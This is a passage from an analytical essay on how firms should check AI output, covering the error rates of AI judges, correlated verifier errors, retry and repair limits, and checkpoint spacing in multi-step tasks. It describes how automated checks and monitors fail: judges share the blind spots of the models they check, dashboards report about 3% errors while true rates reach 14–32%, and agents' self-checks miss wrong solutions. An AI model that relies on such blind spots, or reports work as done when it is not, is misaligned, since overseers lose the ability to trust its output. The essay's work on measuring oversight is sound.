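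Rajput and colleagues think this gives up the savings, because their system sends every rejected answer to an expensive model. The result looks much better for a firm whose alternative is a human expert, since the judge would release 54% of the answers and about 4% of those would be wrong.

All of these models are small or old. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested some newer ones on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and each containing five planted errors. A single review found between 20% and 40% of the errors on average, depending on the reviewer and set-up. GPT-5.4 did best. These figures can't be used directly in the formula as false acceptance rates, because a reviewer who finds one error out of five already has a reason to reject the output. Song also used an automated matcher to identify which errors each review had found,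 and it may have missed some findings written in English because the planted errors were described in Korean.

Today's best models probably find more errors than GPT-5.4 did. But they will often check output from equally strong models, and Rajput's results suggest that stronger models' errors are harder to spot.

Even the standard for judging professional work is uncertain, because experts disagree with each other. GDPval has an automated grader that compares a model's output with a human's. It agreed with expert graders 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In both figures, opposite verdicts count as zero agreement, and a tie paired with a win or loss counts as half. The grader is built on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models favour their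 own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for example because they needed internet access.

Neither the grader nor an expert would be a strong check alone, although the gap between them is only five points. If we ignore ties, treat one expert's verdict as the truth and assume that errors are equally common in both directions, the grader has a = f = 0.34, and 45% of the GPT-5 outputs it accepts would be wrong. With a second expert checking instead, 39% of the accepted outputs would still be wrong. Much of that error is disagreement about what counts as good work, which a better grader could not remove.

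### Why a second check adds less than the first

Some mistakes are obvious and others get past nearly every check, so multiplying the error rates of several checks gives the wrong total. If one check accepts 30% of wrong outputs, multiplying gives 9% for two checks and under 3% for three, but these figures are right only if every wrong output is equally likely to get past each check.

Suppose that 10% of wrong outputs always pass, while each of the others has a 22% chance of passing any one check. A single check still accepts 30% of wrong outputs on average, but two checks accept 14%, compared with 9% if the checks were independent. Adding more checks can't reduce the share below 10%. With GPT-5's success rate, at least 13.5% of the accepted outputs would be wrong however many checks the firm added.

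Han (2026) works out the general case in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Let α be the probability that a particular wrong output passes a check. The chance that a wrong output passes k checks is the average of αᵏ, which is larger than the k-th power of the average α whenever α varies. This is because each check removes the easy errors, so the ones left are more likely to pass the next check. The table gives Han's figures for a case in which half of the outputs are good, each check accepts every good output and 30% of wrong ones, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output is 0.3.

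| Checks passed | Share wrong if checks err independently | Share wrong with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

After five checks, a manager who multiplied the rates would expect about one wrong output in 400 and get one in 21.

A firm can estimate the correlation by running a check twice on outputs it knows are wrong. If the check accepts 30% of them in each run and 15% in both runs, instead of the 9% expected if the runs were independent, the correlation is (0.15 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.29. Han stresses that the outputs must contain the AI's own mistakes, because a judge that easily catches other people's errors may still share the AI's blind spots. Planted errors like Song's may therefore give a poor estimate of how a check will perform in use.

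Extra checks also reject more good work. Three independent checks that each reject 10% of good outputs would together reject 27%. Han shows that a long chain of checks can also lower the quality of what gets through, if outputs that nearly always pass are more common among the wrong ones than among the good ones. In one of his examples, a check accepts 67% of good outputs and 30% of wrong ones. The first check therefore helps, but after enough checks, almost everything that still passes is wrong. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so his results don't show how large the effect is in a real workflow.

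### Whether different checkers solve the problem

Han proposes using checkers that differ from the AI and from each other. Using models from several companies doesn't make them differ much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli treated the majority verdict of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

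The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. A standard formula for k correlated votes, k/[1 + (k − 1) × correlation], equates nine judges to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

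People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the shared errors may be disputes over the label, and judges might share fewer errors on questions with clear answers. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. They made mistakes in the same places as ordinary language models, and combining the two brought only small gains. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found dependence within and across six model families. Giving less weight to judges that depended on others improved on a simple majority vote, but Kohli found that the weighting methods he tried closed at most 11% of the gap between his panel and independent judges.

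Song's results are more favourable to mixing models. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors in nearly the same material, and the mixed pair's lead over them was not statistically significant. The benefit may have come mostly from adding a stronger reviewer. The mixed pair still missed about 43% of the errors.

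A checker that uses different evidence seems more promising than one from a different company. The judges with source documents did better for this reason. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case in software, an audit of 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's selected tests. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 bad patches. A second method ran each patch beside the reference solution on new inputs and flagged 260 that behaved differently, including 215 that the full tests had missed. The auditors inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

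### Why a dashboard can hide the errors

A firm that measures errors with its automated check won't see the ones the check accepts. Rajput and colleagues built a system in which a small model answered maths questions, GPT-4o mini checked the answers, and a stronger model replaced the rejected ones. They then retrained the small model on the replacements to improve it, but this made it worse. Between 14% and 32% of the delivered answers were wrong, while the system's dashboard showed an error rate of about 3% throughout.

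The dashboard was so far off because it graded answers with the same checker that had already accepted them. Retraining wasn't the only cause, since the true error rate stayed near 13% in a version without it, about four times the usual dashboard figure. The result comes from one training run, so the exact path of the errors could differ in another, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

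For the same reason, a falling rejection rate may mean either that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that it is making mistakes the check can't recognise. To tell which, the firm needs a separate assessment, such as human grades for a random sample of accepted outputs.

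## When to try again and when to stop

After a check rejects an attempt, the firm can pay for another or give the task to a person. Another attempt at the 404-minute task takes only about 4.5 minutes, but every new attempt is also another chance for a wrong output to pass the check. The tasks that fail repeatedly also tend to be the ones the AI can't do.

### Retrying until the check accepts

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the basic law of retrying. Suppose that attempts are independent and all have the same success rate w. The check accepts any one attempt with probability

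s = w(1 − f) + (1 − w)a

The first acceptance therefore takes 1/s attempts on average. The accepted output is wrong with probability (1 − w)a / s, the same as with a single attempt. Under these assumptions, retrying gives the firm more accepted outputs but doesn't make them more reliable. For GPT-5 and the check from the previous section (a = 0.3, f = 0.1), s is 53.4%, so an acceptance takes 1.9 attempts on average, and 34% of accepted outputs are wrong.

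Suppose an expert reviews whatever the check accepts and sends wrong outputs back for another attempt. A task now ends when a good attempt passes the check, which has probability w(1 − f), or 35.1%, on each try. Every try costs M, and 53.4% of tries also cost a review. The expected time is

(M + sR) / [w(1 − f)] = (4.5 + 0.534 × 109) / 0.351 ≈ 179 minutes

Without the check, it was 291 minutes. With the check, the AI makes slightly more attempts per task (2.8 instead of 2.6), but the expert reads only 1.5 drafts instead of 2.6. This assumes that the check is free and the expert never makes mistakes.

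Retries also greatly reduce the time lost to false rejections. With unlimited tries, a false rejection leads to another attempt instead of the 404-minute redo that follows when only one try is allowed. Eliminating false rejections would save 7 of the 179 minutes, while halving the false acceptance rate would save 28.

A firm that allows more tries can therefore use a stricter check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested this on real software issues, using an AI judge to accept or reject patches. With one attempt per issue, the judge lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method produced plans with no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

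### Why later tries succeed less often

The 179-minute estimate is too optimistic, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. Llama 3 8B, a small model, succeeds in 27% of its attempts at a set of competition math problems. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

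The same thing happens with newer models and more realistic work. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, had GPT-5.4 mini try to fix real bugs in Python projects. It passed the tests on 268 of 449 first attempts, or 60%. When they reran the 181 failures from scratch, it passed on only 30%. They retried each failure five times in all, varying the information in the prompt. It never fixed 63 of them, and it fixed 17 every time.

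Suppose GPT-5 succeeds on 78% of attempts at half of a firm's tasks and never succeeds on the other half. Its average success rate is still 39%, but a task whose first attempt failed probably belongs to the impossible half, so a second attempt succeeds only 14% of the time and a third less than 4%. Without an automated check, the second attempt is already well below the break-even rate of 28%. The check lowers the break-even rate to about 12.5% because the expert no longer reads most of the failures. The table shows the expected minutes per task with the check, when the expert does the task after the last failed attempt.

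| Tries allowed | All tasks equally hard | Half the tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 325 |
| 2 | 274 | 314 |
| 3 | 240 | 324 |
| Unlimited | 179 | half the tasks never finish |

When half the tasks are impossible, the second try saves 11 minutes, but the third loses nearly all of that time. A firm that measured only its average success rate couldn't tell which column applied to it.

Some of the decline may come from the retries themselves. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that a failed attempt left in the model's context misleads the next one. One coding agent solved 76.1% of issues on its first attempt and 81.2% within three, whereas three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model fits this gap almost exactly, but Yang chose one free parameter to match that one number. Two other agents that started afresh each time also fell far short. One solved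 33.2% with one attempt and 49.5% with five, whereas five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Leftover context can't explain these shortfalls, so differences in difficulty between issues probably account for much of the first gap too.

Switching to another model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same tasks. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, solved each problem. Mixing the two gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures had been independent. After 175 agent systems had attempted the same 500 software issues, 26 issues remained unsolved.

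### The ceiling on resampling

When the AI cannot do a task, any attempt the check accepts is wrong. If the check accepts 10% of wrong attempts, the probability that it accepts at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With a check that accepts 1%, the probability is still about 10%.

This matters most when the firm uses accepted outputs unread. If the firm whose AI can't do half the tasks uses a check with a = 0.1 and f = 0.1, 15% of accepted outputs are wrong with one try. With up to ten tries, the AI delivers almost all of the tasks it can do, but also wrong outputs for 65% of those it can't, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises to 41%.

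Early research on retries mostly measured how many tasks a model could solve with repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 times on each issue in a software benchmark, and the share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Retrying a cheaper model could also solve more issues for less money than using a better model once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests, and bad code can pass those tests.

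In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when the tests are wrong. They used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, each with an original set of tests and a much more thorough one. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the thorough tests to check whether those programs worked. On one benchmark, each model wrote at least 200 programs per task.

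Among programs that passed the checks, those from weaker models were wrong more often. This limits how accurate a model can become by retrying, because more tries raise the chance of getting a program that passes but not the chance that a passing program is right. If a strong model's first try is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't catch up with any number of tries. Several of the models couldn't match GPT-4o's first try for this reason.

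Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty of between 0 and 8 to each wrong one that passed, and treated computing as free. The best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, it was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so programs accepted later came increasingly from hard tasks and were more often wrong.

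The size of the effect varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. The share of wrong outputs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could benefit from many more tries when errors did little harm. The experiments cover only short programs and models that are now old. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any check that accepts some wrong outputs. A proof checker accepts practically none, so extra attempts at a formal proof take computing time but add almost no risk of accepting a wrong proof.

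Iyengar derives an exact version. If tasks are equally hard and the workflow uses one of the accepted outputs, the probability of delivering a correct result within n tries is

[w(1 − f) / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the probability that the check accepts anything. For GPT-5 with the original check, the ceiling is 66%, and three tries already reach 59%.

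Iyengar found that a stronger model's errors were harder to catch, which seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. On one of the same benchmarks, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. As with the AI judges in the previous section, both findings can be true because stronger models also make fewer errors. For judges that give a score, Iyengar could remove the effect by resetting the threshold for each model. A firm that changes its model should therefore measure again how many errors its check misses.

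### Fresh attempts and repairs

The retries discussed so far have all been fresh attempts. Many workflows instead use repairs, in which the model revises its failed output using feedback. In experiments that compare repairs with an equal number of fresh attempts, the feedback often helps less than one might expect.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gave small coding models up to eight retries on each programming task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks with fresh attempts and 68.8% when it repaired its failed program using the test results. Telling it only that the program was wrong worked as well as showing it the results. Across the models, 33% to 68% of repairs were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

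The disadvantage had almost disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters, and across six set-ups it shrank as first attempts got better. It may not exist in today's best models. In Ye and colleagues' study, giving GPT-5.4 mini some record of its failure raised the share of failures it fixed from 30% to 35–40%, depending on the record, but none of the gains was statistically significant. Some of the extra fixes also broke other tests, mostly when the agent had seen the previous test results.

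Useful feedback may help simply because it contains good general instructions. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a model write programs for a simulated robot arm and retried 252 failures up to five times:

| Type of retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 68.3% |
| Fresh attempt with advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Fresh attempt with advice from a different kind of failure | 86.1% |
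| Editing the failed program, with matched advice | 21.4% |

Since the advice didn't need to match the failure, the model could have had it from the start. A fixed prompt with such advice raised success on the first attempt from 19.3% to 36.9%, though its wording also differed in other ways. But on a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, advice to grip objects at the centre cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

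Repairing output works better than starting over when the output is nearly right. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), an agent repaired 18 of 27 faulty kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips, while three fresh attempts solved 11 and used about five times as many tokens. The agent kept its best version and returned to it after two repairs without improvement. The test deliberately used code that almost worked, so the result doesn't carry over to attempts that took the wrong approach.

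*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) estimates that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts, and recommends clearing the conversation and starting again at that point. Part of this decline is presumably because the tasks still unsolved after a few attempts are harder, and starting again doesn't make them easier.

Stripe's limit of one repair fits this evidence reasonably well. In Verma's experiment, about half of the total gain came within two retries, and Verma concludes that larger retry budgets are a poor use of resources. That conclusion may be too strict for a firm whose alternative is hours of expert work, because the other half of the gain came later and required only more computing.

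### When repairs do damage

A fresh attempt leaves the old output intact, but a repair can turn a good output into a bad one. The result of a repair depends on how well the agent finds and fixes faults.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how often ten command-line agents detected and repaired their own wrong solutions. They identified the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, graded that solution with the benchmark's official tests, and tracked what the agent did next. The agents checked their own work almost every time. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so they caught and fixed only about 30% of all wrong solutions. The worst agent repaired 24% of the errors it detected, and the best repaired 76%.

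The agents' self-checks were worth running, because accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. But when an agent found nothing wrong, its solution was correct only 52% of the time, so an agent's decision to stop is weak evidence that the work is done.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, work out when another repair helps. Let b be the probability that the current output is already good, p the probability that a repair fixes a bad output, and d the probability that it damages a good one. A repair changes the probability of having a good output by

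(1 − b)p − bd

which is positive only if b < p/(p + d). In their most favourable setting this threshold was 95%, so nearly every output was worth repairing. In a stress test with a deliberately mismatched prompt, it was 29%.

By this formula, a rejected output is more likely to have been good if it came from a better model. When the example check rejects an output from GPT-5, there is an 8% chance that the output was good. For GPT-5.5, which succeeds 84.9% of the time, the chance is 45%, because the check has so few bad outputs to reject. Under the stress-test threshold, repairing rejected outputs would on average help for GPT-5 but do harm for GPT-5.5. In the second case, money may be better spent on reviewing the rejected output again than on repairing it.

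In the stress test, a small model initially answered 70.0% of school mathematics problems correctly. Five forced repairs reduced its accuracy to 11.6%. The drop was this large partly because the loop kept rewriting answers that the judge had accepted. A loop that stopped once most of the judge's eight votes were favourable ended at 69.0%. The researchers' own stopping rule reached 72.2%, which was not clearly better than making no repairs. In the favourable setting, five forced repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the researchers' rule raised it to 84.5%.

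The rule also needs a judge that can tell good answers from bad. With one judge that barely could, the rule cut accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3%. With the same judge, accuracy fell only to 79.3% under a cruder safeguard, which kept the old answer unless the new one beat it by at least five of the eight votes. A firm that doesn't know how good its judge is would be safer with the cruder safeguard.

### Retry budgets

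Most workflows cap the number of attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a capped loop can fail, by running out of attempts or by accepting a wrong result. Raising the cap makes running out less common but accepting a wrong result more common. Accepting a wrong result usually costs more than an escalation, so a firm shouldn't set its cap simply to minimise escalations.

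Limiting the attempts at each step may not limit the total. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, consider workflows in which a later step can send work back to an earlier one for repair, which restores the earlier step's attempts. If each step has its own repair allowance, two steps can keep reopening each other forever. The paper proves that a single repair allowance for the whole workflow prevents this. The maximum number of attempts is then the sum of the steps' own limits, multiplied by one more than the number of repairs allowed. Three steps with four attempts each could use 12 attempts without repairs, and 36 with an allowance of two.

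A firm with many tasks can also move its budget between them. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) finds that, over a range of budgets, moving on from a task sooner solves more tasks than working on each one until it is solved. The advantage shrinks when the check is imperfect, because work on the hardest tasks then also stops under the persistent method whenever the check accepts a wrong answer. Iyengar tried stopping each task at its first acceptance and spending the savings on unsolved tasks. This raised success by only about half a percentage point, because most of the unsolved tasks were too hard for any of the models.

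### A stopping rule

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) proposes that a language model stop generating outputs once the expected improvement over the best score so far no longer covers the cost of another output. This rule adapts the economist Martin Weitzman's 1970s solution to the "Pandora's box" problem, in which a person pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and keeps the best one. Each box corresponds to another output. *BEACON* (2025) updates its estimate of the possible improvement after each output, and continues for longer when that estimate is less certain.

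Both methods take the score as the thing to maximise. A firm with an imperfect check must also count the errors that get through. It should try again if

**uH > M + C + eL**

Here u is the probability that the next try gives an output the firm will use, C is the expected cost of checking and reviewing that output, and e is the probability that it is wrong and escapes. If the firm uses accepted outputs unread, u = s and e = (1 − w)a, where w is the success rate for that try. As long as w only falls from one try to the next, the firm needs to look just one try ahead, because a try that isn't worth making now won't become worthwhile later. Better instructions or a stronger model can raise w and justify starting again.

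The table applies the rule to the firm whose AI can't do half the tasks, with a = 0.1 and f = 0.1. The firm uses accepted outputs without reading them. A redo costs $361, an attempt costs $4, and the check is free.

| Loss from an escaped error | Tries worth making |
|---|---|
| $361 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 2 |
| $2,000 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 0 |

If an escaped error costs $1,000, the first try saves $149 in expected redo costs and adds $61 in expected losses. The second saves $89 and adds $82, so it barely covers its own $4 cost. The third saves $55 and adds $93, so two tries are best. That would be true even if attempts were free, because the risk of an escaped error far outweighs the cost of computing. If an escaped error costs $10,000, the firm shouldn't use any output unread, though it may still gain by having an expert review what the check accepts.

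To apply the rule, the firm needs the success rate for each successive try, based on grades that don't come from the check. The acceptance rate is a poor substitute because it never falls below a. In this example, the check would still accept one attempt in ten once the AI had no chance of doing the task.

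## How often to check work that has many steps

Under the rules so far, a check accepts or rejects an attempt as a whole. But a long task produces intermediate results, and a firm can check some of those too. Checking after every step takes a lot of attention. Checking only at the end takes less when all goes well, but one early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and the AI then has to start over.

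### How errors compound

Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake. Then n steps all succeed with probability qⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
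| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column is ln 0.5 / ln q, rounded up. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) stress an encouraging consequence of this formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the tasks an AI can finish ten times as long.

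### The checkpoint law

Zhao and colleagues work out how far apart the checks should be. The AI does k steps and a check examines the result. If the check rejects it, the AI goes back to the last accepted result and does all k steps again. Let ε be the probability that a step goes wrong, and c the cost of a check, measured in model calls, with one call per step. Each try at a segment costs k + c and passes with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so a segment takes 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ tries on average. A task of n steps has n/k segments, which gives

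**expected cost = (n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)ᵏ**

When errors are rare and checks fairly cheap, the cost per step is roughly 1 + c/k + εk. The term c/k is the cost of checking and falls as the interval grows, while εk is the cost of repeated work and rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, so

**best k ≈ √(c/ε)**

A check that costs four times as much should therefore be run half as often. The exact optimal number of steps between checks is ½[√(c² + 4c/β) − c], where β = −ln(1 − ε).

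With a step error of 0.049 and a check that costs 4 calls, the shortcut gives 9 steps and the exact formula about 7. For a task of 16 steps, the expected costs are:

| Check after every | Expected cost in model calls |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 84 |
| 2 steps | 53 |
| 4 steps | 39 |
| 8 steps | 36 |
| 16 steps (only at the end) | 45 |

Checking every step is by far the worst choice here. On a long task, checking at any interval from 5 to 10 steps costs at most 4% more than the minimum, so the exact interval within that range hardly matters.

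The law resembles J. W. Young's rule from the 1970s for how often a computer should save a long calculation. Young's interval is longer by a factor of √2 because a crash is noticed immediately and loses, on average, half a segment of work. A wrong step stays hidden until the next check, so the AI has to repeat the whole segment.

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 calculations with numbers of up to 16 digits, where each calculation started from the previous result. They estimated the step error of 0.049 on separate chains and fixed their forecasts in advance. When a check counted as 1, 4 or 16 calls, the interval with the lowest total, among those they tried, was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as forecast. In a further test on 100 new chains, with a check counted as 0.874 calls, their rule gave an interval of four steps. The total was 25.2 calls per chain,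 exactly as forecast, and one chain failed.

The check in these tests was a program that could compute the right answer itself, and the researchers assigned its price. The results confirm the arithmetic of going back and trying again, but they don't show that a firm can find such a check for a legal memo. The mathematical law also assumes that the AI can undo its steps, so it doesn't cover actions such as payments, which need approval beforehand.

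### When a person does the checking

A human review can cost hundreds of times as much as an AI step. In the running example, a review takes 109 minutes and the AI's entire attempt takes 4.5. When reviews cost this much, the square-root shortcut recommends checking far too rarely. With c = 400 and the same step error, it recommends a check every 90 steps, while the exact optimum is every 19. Checking every 90 steps would cost about nine times as much as checking every 19, because nearly every segment would contain an error and each failure would require another review.

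As checks get more expensive, the best interval between them approaches 1/β, which is about 20 steps here. A segment of that length passes about 37% of the time. So even when checks are very expensive, a firm shouldn't let the AI run much past the point where the firm expects one error.

A firm can leave more steps between thorough checks by also running a lighter automated check on each step. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, each step has a 5% chance of being wrong. The automated check uses 0.2 calls, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of good ones, while a perfect check uses 2 calls. With only the perfect check, the firm should run it every 5 steps, for a total of 1.81 calls per step. If the firm adds the automated check on every step, it can run the perfect check every 51 steps, and the total falls to 1.41 calls per step.

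Automated checks on each step can't always replace the later check. The check from earlier sections, which accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of good ones, would cut the error rate per step from 5% to 1.7% if the AI retried each rejected step. After 20 steps, 29% of results would still contain an error, compared with 64% without any checks.

### Chains that a person checks once

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic theory on a similar idea, but count only human time. A firm's work is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have the AI do it and check the output. The AI can also do several consecutive steps, passing each result straight to the next, while the person checks only the last one. The expected human time for such a chain is

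**t / ∏q**

where t is the time to request and check one attempt at the last step, and ∏q is the product of the success rates of all the steps. If the steps are identical, this is the checkpoint law with free AI time, and the best length for a chain is again 1/β.

Demirer and colleagues' main example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist does the first and last steps, and the AI can do the three in between. They give no numbers for this example, so the ones below are invented.

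| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the data | 20 | 18 | 80% |
| Build the analysis | 90 | 30 | 90% |
| Draft the report | 60 | 30 | 95% |

It seems better for the person to find the data, because that takes them 20 minutes, while checking the AI's work would take them 18/0.8 = 22.5 minutes. The comparison changes once the AI is doing the other two steps.

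| Arrangement | Expected human minutes |
|---|---|
| Person does all three steps | 170 |
| Person finds the data and checks the AI's analysis and report separately | 85 |
| Person finds the data, AI chains the analysis and report | 55 |
| AI chains all three steps | 44 |

Adding the data step to the chain raises the time spent on the report from 35 minutes to 44, because more reports fail, but it saves the 20 minutes spent finding the data. The AI would have to find the right data 90% of the time to beat the person at that step alone, but only 64% of the time when the step is part of the chain.

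A step that is too hard for the AI still breaks the chain. If the AI found the right data only half the time, the full chain would take 70 minutes. Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, quotes co-author Peyman Shahidi saying that one very hard task would "undermine the entire operation". The order of the work therefore matters. A lecturer prepares research, slides and examples in one block, which the AI can do as a chain, whereas a tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions.

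### Why small improvements can reorganise the work

Demirer and colleagues also show that a small improvement in AI can abruptly change the best arrangement. In their two-step example, the first step is hard for the AI and the second is easy. A person needs 6 units of time to do the first step and 8 to do the second. Checking takes 3.5 units for the first and 4 for the second. The hard step is as difficult for the AI as eleven easy ones in a row, so an AI that succeeds on the easy step 90% of the time succeeds on the hard one only 31% of the time.

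If the AI's success rate on the easy step is below 50%, the person should do everything. Between 50% and about 92%, the AI should do only the easy step. Above about 92%, the AI should do both steps in a chain, even though it fails at the hard step more than half the time.

The time the work takes doesn't drop suddenly at the threshold, but further improvements save much more time beyond it. Raising the success rate on the easy step from 90% to 92% saves 0.1 units of time, while raising it from 93% to 95% saves 2.2 units. A firm that has gained little from several better models could therefore gain a lot from the next, provided it reorganises the work.

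### Evidence that AI use is clustered

If firms use chains, the steps they give to AI should be consecutive. Demirer and colleagues tested this with O\*NET, a US government database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify the tasks people do with AI, and had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in order. Runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled the order. In a catalogue of business processes where practitioners had recorded the order of the steps, the average was 1.16, again longer than expected by chance.

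Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was also done with AI, after controlling for the type of work. AI use two tasks away made no clear difference. The theory also predicts less AI use where the steps suited to AI are scattered. The business-process data supported this, but in the O\*NET data the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

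This is weak evidence for chains. The data show which tasks people do with AI, but not whether anyone checks the output between them. Someone who uses Claude for an analysis, reads it carefully and then uses Claude for the report would count as a run of two. Most runs are also only one task long, since the averages are 1.45 and 1.16.

### Whether the last check catches early mistakes

In GPT-6 Astra's calculations, a wrong step nearly always makes the final number wrong, so a check at the end can detect it. A final check may miss the use of last year's data in a report, because the report may look just as good as one based on this year's. The theory of chains makes this problem easy to overlook because it assumes that the person checking the work only needs the skill to judge the last step.

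Suppose the data scientist notices only half of the reports that use the wrong data but catches all other errors. The expected time for the full chain falls from 44 minutes to 39 because the data scientist sends fewer reports back, but 11% of the accepted reports are wrong. The chain saves 16 minutes per report compared with finding the data by hand. That saving disappears if a wrong report takes more than about two and a half hours to correct.

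AI judges also have trouble with long runs, and people miss errors in long records too. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well AI judges find mistakes in records of agents' work. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower, although one Gemini model stayed fairly stable when it reasoned before answering. Long runs may also be harder to judge for reasons other than length.

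The firm could instead check early for the mistakes that are hardest to see later. In the example, an automated test might confirm that the data cover the right year and region. If the test caught every wrong dataset, the AI could retry that step without a person's help, and the expected human time would fall to 35 minutes. That is less than the 44 minutes for the full chain, even if the person reading the report never missed an error.

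### Whether longer chains take longer to check

Demirer and colleagues argue that a report takes the same effort to verify whether or not the AI also found the data. This seems right for someone who only reads the report, but that reviewer would probably miss errors in the data. A careful reviewer would open the dataset, and if that added more than about 8 minutes to each review, the data scientist would do better to find the data by hand.

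Zhao and colleagues work out how often to check when longer segments take more calls to check. If the number of calls is strictly proportional to the number of steps, the AI's output should be checked after every step, because waiting saves no calls on checking and wastes more work. If a check takes a fixed v calls plus η for each step, the original formula gives the best interval with c = v/(1 + η). When v is 4, raising η from 0 to 3 shortens the best interval from about 7 steps to 4.

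A single late check therefore suits work whose finished result can be tested, such as a program with a good test suite. The suite takes about as long to run after fifty edits as after five. A late check suits an audit much less, because the auditor has to trace each figure back to its source.

### Whether step errors are independent

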